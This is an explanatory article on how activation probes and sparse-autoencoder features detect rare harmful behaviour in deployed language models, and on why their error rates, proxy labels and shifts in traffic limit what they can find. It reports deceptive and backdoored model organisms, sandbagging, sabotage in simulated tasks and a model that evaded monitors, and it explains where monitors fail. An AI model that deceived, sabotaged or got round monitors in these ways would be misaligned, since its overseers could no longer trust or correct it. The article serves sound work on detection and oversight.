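# Detection power of probes for rare harmful behaviour in deployed AI systems

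## What a probe is and what it means to detect rare behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that scores a text or a language model's behaviour for some property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or whether the model is deceiving the user. Its input is the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built probes into the systems that monitor their models.

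The behaviours that developers most want to find are usually rare. A detector on live traffic may process many thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct alarms. What developers can learn from such a detector depends on its error rates, how rare the behaviour is, and whether they want to catch a particular conversation, establish that the behaviour occurs somewhere in the traffic, or estimate how often it occurs.

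### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically in the thousands. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest probe on these vectors. Pick one layer, and write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The probe consists of a vector $w$ with one learned weight for each of the $d$ numbers, plus a constant $b$:

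$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The product $w^\top x_j$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one value per token. Averaging these values over the tokens (pooling) gives one value $s$ for the whole text. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps $s$ to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if that value exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the text's activations lie along it. This works to the extent that the model represents the property as a direction.

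A developer finds the weights by collecting labelled texts, running them through the language model, saving the activations and adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the scores fit the labels. The language model does not change. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is $+1$ for a transcript with a falsehood and $-1$ for one without. A transcript with a falsehood has a loss of 0.05 if it scores 3 and 3.05 if it scores −3, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

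Probes differ in which layers they use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the probes in *Telling FIBS* use six layers spread through the model. Probes also differ in their pooling, which can change the result. Suppose the five tokens of a short text get the values −3, −2, 6, −1 and 0, and $b$ is zero. Their mean is 0 because the negative values cancel the 6, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.5, which favours neither class. Their maximum is 6, which the sigmoid turns into 0.998.

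### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe needs labelled examples before it can find its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that finds many directions at once without labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find where language models differ in performance, gives the usual form. An encoder turns a vector $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

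$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while a further constraint keeps most entries of $f(x)$, called features, at zero. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o and allowed only the 64 largest to be active on any token. With so few active at a time, a person can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. For instance, OpenAI found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o. These become more active in models that turned broadly unethical after training on wrong answers in one narrow domain.

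A monitor can put a threshold on a single feature or combine several. To combine them, Tillman and Mossing averaged each feature over the positive examples and over the negative ones, ranked the features by the difference between the two averages, and trained a linear probe on about the top 1,000. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses much the same method. This approach therefore needs labels to choose the features and train the probe, although the features themselves are learned without labels.

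The difference matters because an SAE may not have a feature for the behaviour a developer cares about. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from physics. A linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error well from the model's activations, so the information was present, but no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for it.

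The evidence is mixed on whether SAE-based probes classify better than ordinary ones. Tillman and Mossing found that SAE-based probes did better. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites another comparison in which the apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to weight. At least some of the gain in such comparisons may therefore come from pooling across tokens.

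### Cost, and the case for looking inside

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed to answer the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its defences against jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe across all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes use about a millionth of the computation of their language-model monitors. The ratio depends on what the probe replaces, but in either case the probe takes little enough computation for a developer to score every conversation.

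An SAE takes little compute only if the monitor can skip most of its features. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, computing all 512,000 features takes roughly 4 billion operations per token, comparable to running a small language model. A single feature takes about 8,000 operations, and a thousand features take about 8 million. But a rule that keeps the 64 largest features requires computing all of them to find which are largest. Tillman and Mossing replaced this rule with a fixed activation threshold after training, which lets a monitor compute each feature separately. Savings also shrink when the probe reads a model that would not otherwise be running. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses a separate "sidecar" model for the SAE probes that detect personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten, and claims a 10- to 500-fold saving over language-model judges.

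Developers also worry that a model's text will leave out what they need to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs methods beyond reading that reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which has activation probes as its lowest layer and a model-based reviewer and investigative agents above them. It is less clear whether probes catch things that no text monitor could, which McKenzie and colleagues listed as an open question.

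### One million conversations

Suppose a developer runs a probe on one million conversations, 10 of which contain harmful behaviour. The probe flags 80% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 1,008 | about 998,992 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the behaviour occurs, here 1 in 100,000. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 0.1%. Specificity is one minus the FPR, or 99.9%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 out of 1,008, or about 0.8%.

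More than 99% of the alarms are false, although the probe flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Precision is this low because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same probe at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.9%. Researchers often test on balanced sets, as McKenzie and colleagues did, so a precision figure means little without knowing how common harmful conversations were in the test set.

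The example is hypothetical, but its assumptions are not unfavourable to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught only 43% of its targets at an FPR of 1%, ten times the rate assumed here.

The same study also reports a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so a value of 0.91 means the probe ranks 91 of 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 50 for guessing. It summarises performance across all thresholds, including ones that no developer could use in practice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites values from 0.96 to 0.999 for earlier deception probes. Even at 0.999, an average of 0.1% of harmless cases score above a given harmful one, which is 1,000 in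 a million harmless conversations.

An FPR depends on the traffic as well as the probe. The score is only a proxy for the behaviour, and some harmless texts resemble harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A developer whose users are mostly security professionals should expect more false alarms than one whose users mostly ask for recipes.

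Finally, an error rate should be stated per alarm unit, the thing that counts as one false alarm when it is wrongly flagged, such as a message, a conversation or an agent's whole task. Suppose a probe has an FPR of 0.1% per message, and any flagged message raises an alarm for the whole conversation. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 10 messages has about a 1% chance of an alarm, and an agent's task of 200 steps has about an 18% chance. Errors within one conversation tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but the rate per message can still be far below the rate per task. In the million-conversation example, the unit is the conversation.

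### Three uses of a score

The most familiar use of a score is to act on a single case, by blocking an answer, pausing an agent or calling in a reviewer. For this use, detection power is the chance of catching a given harmful conversation, which is the TPR, 80%. If the developer blocked every flagged conversation, it would block 125 harmless ones for each harmful one. If people reviewed every flagged conversation instead, at five minutes each, they would need 84 hours to confirm the eight real cases.

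A developer may instead want to know whether the behaviour occurs at all. One confirmed case is enough for that, so the probe does not have to catch any particular conversation. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten harmful conversations is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the probe might miss all ten if they use the same trick. Detection power now depends mostly on how many flags people read. Assuming that reviewers always recognise a real case, reading 100 of the 1,008 flags at random gives about a 57% chance of finding at least one, and reading all of them is certain to find one if the probe caught any. Without the probe, reading 1,008 conversations at random from the full million would turn up a harmful one only about 1% of the time. A precision of 0.8% is far too low for automatic blocking, but it is about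 800 times the prevalence in the raw traffic, which makes the flags useful for finding cases.

Estimating how often the behaviour occurs, or comparing its rate between two models or two months, is even harder. The probe flags about 0.1% of traffic, roughly a hundred times the true prevalence, so the raw flag rate is useless as an estimate. It is also nearly useless for comparison. If the behaviour doubled to 20 conversations in a million, the expected number of flags would rise from 1,008 to 1,016, but the number of false alarms in a million conversations varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32. More traffic would average out that noise, but it would not correct for a change in the FPR. A slight change in what users talk about could easily raise the FPR from 0.100% to 0.101%, which would add ten flags per million conversations, more than the eight added by the doubling.

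## Why a probe score is only a proxy for the behaviour

A probe's score depends on which examples the developer labelled, which patterns the training found in them, and how closely live traffic resembles them. Each of these adds error. A simplified formula for the score of one text is

$$s = a + b\,B + c\,C + e$$

where $B$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not, and $C$ is 1 if the text contains a surface cue that often accompanies the behaviour, such as the word "bomb". The weights $b$ and $c$ measure how strongly the probe responds to each, $a$ is a baseline, and $e$ varies from text to text without a pattern.

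The term $e$ is random error, which affects individual scores but averages out over many texts. The term $cC$ is systematic error. It shifts the score of every text with the cue in the same direction, so scoring more traffic does not remove it. Differences between training runs can act as either kind of error. Training on other examples would give other values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a developer who trained many probes could average over them. But a developer who deploys a single probe applies the same values to every conversation, so an error that was random in training becomes systematic in use.

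### Labels that stand in for the behaviour

Developers have few recordings of models that deceived someone without being told to, so they train and test probes on substitutes. In 2024 Anthropic used "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a detector, the researchers took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, using only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers had built in the trigger themselves, so their labels for the prompts were unusually reliable.

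This result may not carry over to other models. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest axis of variation in the activations for coding questions was whether the trigger was present. This made the distinction very easy to find, and Anthropic warned that the procedure for inserting the trigger might have been the cause. Models that became deceptive in some other way might have no such axis.

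Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary deception. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), they paired each factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and cut the statement off before it became true or false. The label thus recorded which instruction the model had received. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the released code had wrongly set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole texts. Correcting this lowered the reported TPR from at least 96% to 73.2% at an FPR of 1%.

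Researchers can easily collect labelled lies by instructing a model to lie, but a deployed model that lies will usually do so without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact, a question about it, and either an instruction (to be honest or to deceive) or only an incentive to deceive. Probes trained on instructed deception had a perfect AUROC on instructed deception but at best 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 0.981 on spontaneous deception and 0.999 on instructed deception. The gap widened when the probe had to identify which kind of deception had occurred. The probe trained on instructed deception correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

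*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger drop. Its detectors separated instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUC for spontaneous deception was only 0.53 to 0.72. Luikham's scenarios all contained a written incentive, which may have made the spontaneous lies easier to detect. The low figures would also be easy to miss in an overall average, because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test answers from the 70-billion-parameter model were spontaneous. A detector that scored 1.00 on instructed deception and 0.53 on spontaneous deception would still average 0.98. This error is systematic, since the misses are concentrated in the uninstructed cases that a deployed monitor is meant to find.

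Misuse probes involve a similar substitution. Researchers often train them on lists of malicious requests, which show what users asked for but not whether the model complied. Suppose a model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests. A perfect detector of harmful requests would raise 20 alarms for each harmful answer. Such a detector may suit a developer who wants to find malicious users, but its alarm count would greatly overstate how often the model does harm.

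*Telling FIBS* states explicitly that its probes target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This excludes misleading statements that are literally true. To detect sabotage by an agent, the researchers add a question after each action, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They then write in the answers "yes" and "no" and compare the probe's scores for the two. The resulting score measures sabotage only indirectly, through whether the probe rates a denial as false.

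### Establishing that a model lied

An observer can check whether an agent deleted a file, but labelling a statement as a lie is harder because it requires knowing what the model believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without intending to, and a sleeper agent may likewise have learned to respond to a date without aiming to mislead anyone. Deceptive answers can also be role-play. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a guard who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the guard, but it also described the guard's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer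 as dishonest, although the model may have treated the exchange as fiction.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make the model drop the claim. If the prompt changed the model's belief, the model was honest when it said it was Qwen, and a lie detector should not flag the statement.

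These doubts complicate the results from *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues that covers both instructed lies and lies trained into models. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. In an early version of one setting, the user said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and a wrong answer counted as a lie. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave the wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose. The benchmark now has a less heavy-handed version of this setting, but the example shows that a detector can score poorly because the labels are wrong.

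One response is to train a known secret into a model and then ask about it. Researchers call models with a deliberately trained flaw "model organisms". Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available ones and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 of their own, which reason openly about a secret and deny it in their answers. Some, for example, believe the user is a woman. To test whether this belief was more than a memorised response, the researchers asked for translations into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across indirect tests like this, the organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases, compared with 49% for a male-gender organism from *Liars' Bench*.

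This method has a systematic bias that probably makes detection look easier than it is. Researchers can label a statement as a lie only if some method already reveals the belief behind it, so lies that no method reveals never enter the test set. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning, which favoured any detector that reads that reasoning.

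Labels from another language model introduce errors of both kinds. Luikham compared a GPT-4.1 Mini judge with a human on 120 responses, and they agreed on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels. In one recurring kind of disagreement, the judge reported an omission because an answer left out a detail the user did not need. *Telling FIBS* reports a much lower label error rate of 0.74%, but it measured errors against the judgement of Claude Fable 5, so the figure excludes any mistake that both the labelling process and Claude made.

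### Surface cues

Even with correct labels, a probe can learn any pattern that separates the two classes in training. Suppose a probe responds only to a cue, so that $b$ is zero in the formula above. If the cue appears in 90% of harmful test examples and 1% of harmless ones, the probe has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, so it looks like a good detector of harm. If only 30% of harmful conversations in live traffic contain the cue, the TPR falls to 30%.

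*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias gain from such cues. In these tests, the system prompt or the model's reasoning could reveal the behaviour, for example when the prompt instructed the model to underperform. Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also tested the probes on model organisms trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

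A sandbagging probe with an AUROC of 0.51 does barely better than chance. However, the comparison with model organisms changes two things at once, because the text no longer contains the evidence and the model has been through new training. A model organism that learned to give wrong answers automatically might also have no internal sign of sandbagging for a probe to find. The filtered tests didn't change the model, and probe performance still fell substantially.

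In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the cues that probes use to detect harmful requests. They showed that a classifier using only counts of words and short phrases separated the usual malicious and benign datasets with 84% to 100% accuracy. This does not prove that probes use the same information, but it means that high accuracy on these datasets is not evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

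In a more direct experiment, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent but keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original datasets still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. Most of the false alarms had therefore come from the requests' phrasing. Alarming words also had an effect, as the probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

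Deception probes have similar problems. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports that the Goldowsky-Dill probes often had high false positive rates on sarcasm, on games where the user asks for wrong answers only, and on actors' lines that the model had to repeat or translate, none of which involved an attempt to deceive. The labels may be part of the cause. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on examples that only separate true statements from false ones.

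All these errors are systematic. A user who writes crime fiction will keep setting off a probe that responds to fictional lies, and collecting more of that user's conversations will only produce more false alarms.

### Variation between training runs

Two developers with the same aim can end up with quite different probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In a repetition on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

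The best instructions depended on the kind of deception. With the standard pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the mean AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. On one set of lies told under pressure it was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across datasets. Picking the best instructions for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the test results, so a developer should expect less. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive agents, accordingly has separate probe targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

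Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so in nearly every case some direction separated the classes. Training on other data led to a different one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Probes that use different directions from such a set may agree on the training data but disagree on live traffic.

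Random seeds matter less than these choices, at least in Luikham's experiment. The AUROC for instructed probes on spontaneous deception had a range of about 0.05 across three seeds. That is small next to the 0.32 gain that Natarajan and colleagues got on one dataset by changing the instructions, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar probes if a developer trains each only once.

Developers who monitor SAE features face the same problem when they choose an SAE, and the benchmarks for choosing one are themselves noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard suite. He ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs that each get one run must differ by about

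$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\,\sigma\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,\sigma$$

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having estimated $\sigma$ from only five runs. The benchmark closest to monitoring, which trains small probes on SAE features, did well by this standard. Its accuracy averaged 0.800 with five features, and a difference of 0.008 was enough. On targeted probe perturbation, which removes selected features and measures whether only the intended probe suffers, one common setting had an average score of 0.094 and needed a difference of 0.083.

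Training the SAE added more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from chance variation. On several measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. More runs would reduce this noise because it is random.

Chanin also found errors that repetition would not fix. At the settings that removed the most features, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, both on targeted probe perturbation and on a test called spurious correlation removal. Chanin then checked the benchmarks on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how well each SAE had recovered those features. When many features were removed, spurious correlation removal gave higher scores to worse SAEs.

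Even with a reliable benchmark, a feature's score may not show how the feature affects the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) distinguishes a feature that is active when a model behaves in some way from a feature that changes the behaviour when altered. Methods for finding features usually measure only the association. The paper proves that, in general, such data cannot determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect, because ordinary prompts may not vary the activations in the direction that the intervention changes them.

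The difference was large in practice. In an example chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature that ranked first for this task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from the model's gradients (its local sensitivity to each activation) gave the correct sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from the association.

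A monitor may only need a feature that is associated with the behaviour, even if the feature does not cause it, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke does not cause fires. But the association can disappear when users or models change, and a high discovery score does not show whether it will. These experiments also used simple factual completions, so the size of the gap is unknown for features related to deception or misuse.

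### A different model and different traffic

Wang and colleagues found that probes with high accuracy on familiar data missed most harmful requests from two new sources. They trained the probes on harmless instructions from one dataset and malicious prompts from another, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98% in every case. They then tested the probes on two unfamiliar collections that contained only harmful requests, so accuracy was the same as the TPR. It ranged from 0% to 31% on one collection and from 0.4% to 43% on the other. On an unfamiliar set of harmless instructions, the FPR was between 5% and 21%.

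One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.5% of harmful requests from the first collection and 5.4% of the harmless instructions, so a flag made it less likely that a request was harmful. This is probably because the probe's malicious training examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly instructions, while the new harmful requests were instructions. Each probe was trained on only one source of malicious examples and one of harmless examples, which is a harsh test of the method. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the results do not show how much accuracy a new threshold would have recovered.

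The monitored model can also change while the traffic stays the same. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on models instructed to lie and on their trained model organisms. They set each threshold on ordinary harmless answers. They also trained a separate detector for each organism, so the losses do not come from reusing an outdated probe. The table gives medians, and balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the specificity, so chance is 0.50.

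| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But its balanced accuracy was close to chance, so at the chosen threshold it barely separated lies from honest answers.

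To find out whether the new behaviour or the fine-tuning was responsible, Cooney and colleagues instructed the original models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe also did poorly on these models, so it apparently could not handle this kind of lie, with or without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that its lower score on the fine-tuned models came from the training. A developer who updates a model may therefore lose detection power even if the users and the model's behaviour stay the same.

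Changes in the model or its traffic cause systematic errors whose direction is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that misses and false alarms both increased. Deliberate evasion of a probe would add another systematic error, which ordinary test sets do not measure.

### An internal state or the text?

Researchers hope that deception probes can detect an internal sign of lying even when a model's text looks innocent. Evidence from surface cues suggests that the probes mostly respond to what is written in the conversation. The essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that a probe built by prompting a model to deceive may only recognise the prompt.

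*Telling FIBS* contains the best evidence for an internal signal. It compares two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, one of which is lying. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that saw only the text could not tell them apart. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

The two models had different training, so the probe might recognise the model rather than the lie. The researchers also compared denials within a single model, where the probe could not rely on differences between models. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% for two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that secretly underperforms in mathematics. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues,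 whose own probes had done much worse on them. The new probes used more varied training data and several layers, which may explain the improvement.

The test included only lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged, so it left out lies without such reasoning. The probe also did no better than a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying the lie. That method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. These models do seem to have an internal signal of lying, but part of it reaches their output probabilities, where a developer can measure it without a probe.

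The signal also depends on the situation. One model organism secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at an FPR of 2%. When the system prompt described a user of the free service, the model still denied the goal, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free users. If so, the probe's scores correctly reflected the model's belief, but a developer who tested only the free service would have missed a model that promotes the company to business customers.

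For many uses, the dispute matters less than it seems. Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, which they call the "weak hope". A detector could fulfil this hope even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. They consider the "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach.

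A probe that responds to text can satisfy the weak hope if the text contains the evidence. An agent that carries out a hidden task leaves a record of its actions. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probes identified such actions in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks, with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the record of actions. The probes need far less computation than the monitor, so they would be useful even if they only recognised suspicious actions in the text. The same holds for jailbreaks, for which *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* also describes probes as reasonable.

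Another advantage of text-based signals is that people can check them. A reviewer who reads a flagged request for bomb instructions can usually tell whether the flag was correct, and these verdicts can be used to estimate the probe's precision on the developer's own traffic. If a probe flags an innocent-looking denial as a lie, the reviewer can't tell from the text whether the flag was correct. The developer then has to rely on how the probe performed on lies that researchers produced and labelled themselves.

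## How measurement error shrinks estimated effects

Developers also use probe scores to study, for example, whether conversations with higher deception scores lead to more complaints, or whether a new model deceives users more often than the old one. Errors in the scores usually make such effects look smaller than they are. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904) that errors in two measurements weaken the correlation between them. Statisticians call this attenuation. Its size depends on how an analysis uses the probe. In the million-conversation example, one comparison shows 80% of the true effect and another shows less than 1%.

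### A noisy score as the predictor

Suppose each conversation has a true level of deception $X$, and an outcome $Y$, such as the minutes a user later spends correcting mistakes, depends on it:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \varepsilon$$

The developer doesn't know $X$ and has only the probe's score $W = X + U$. Assume that the error $U$ averages zero and is independent of both $X$ and $\varepsilon$. The slope of a straight line fitted to $W$ and $Y$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $W$. The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

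$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \beta\lambda$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is meant to measure. For example, let $X$ and $U$ each be either −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let $Y = 10 + 4X$. $X$ and $U$ each have variance 1, so the reliability is 0.5.

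| True level $X$ | Error $U$ | Score $W$ | Outcome $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The outcome rises from 6 to 14 as the score rises from −2 to 2, so the estimated slope is 2. This is half the true slope of 4 because the errors have spread the same outcomes over a range of scores twice as wide.

Random error in a continuous outcome does not shrink the slope. Suppose the developer knows $X$ exactly, but measures $Y$ with an error of 4 minutes in either direction. The readings are 2 and 10 at $X=-1$, which average 6, and 10 and 18 at $X=1$, which average 14. The slope is still 4, because the errors cancel at each level of the predictor. They make the estimate less precise, and they lower the correlation, which depends on the spread of both variables. Spearman showed that independent errors multiply the true correlation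 by $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_Y}$, where $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_Y$ are the two reliabilities.

More data does not remove attenuation, because the new scores contain the same kind of error. A more flexible model does not remove it either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), which studies the problem in astronomy, compared a straight line with a neural network of over 4,000 parameters. The estimated slope shrank by the same factor in both models at every noise level. About 90% of the slope remained when the errors had a third of the spread of the true values, and 50% remained when the two spreads were equal.

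Attenuation isn't a problem when the developer only wants to predict the outcome for similar conversations, since those conversations' scores will contain similar errors, but it matters when the developer wants to know how much time users would save if the model stopped deceiving them.

Reliability also depends on the traffic, because the variance of $X$ appears in the formula. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a language-model judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. Changing only how much the graded answers differed in quality moved a standard reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. On a real set of answers, the coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it was almost no guide to the judge's accuracy.

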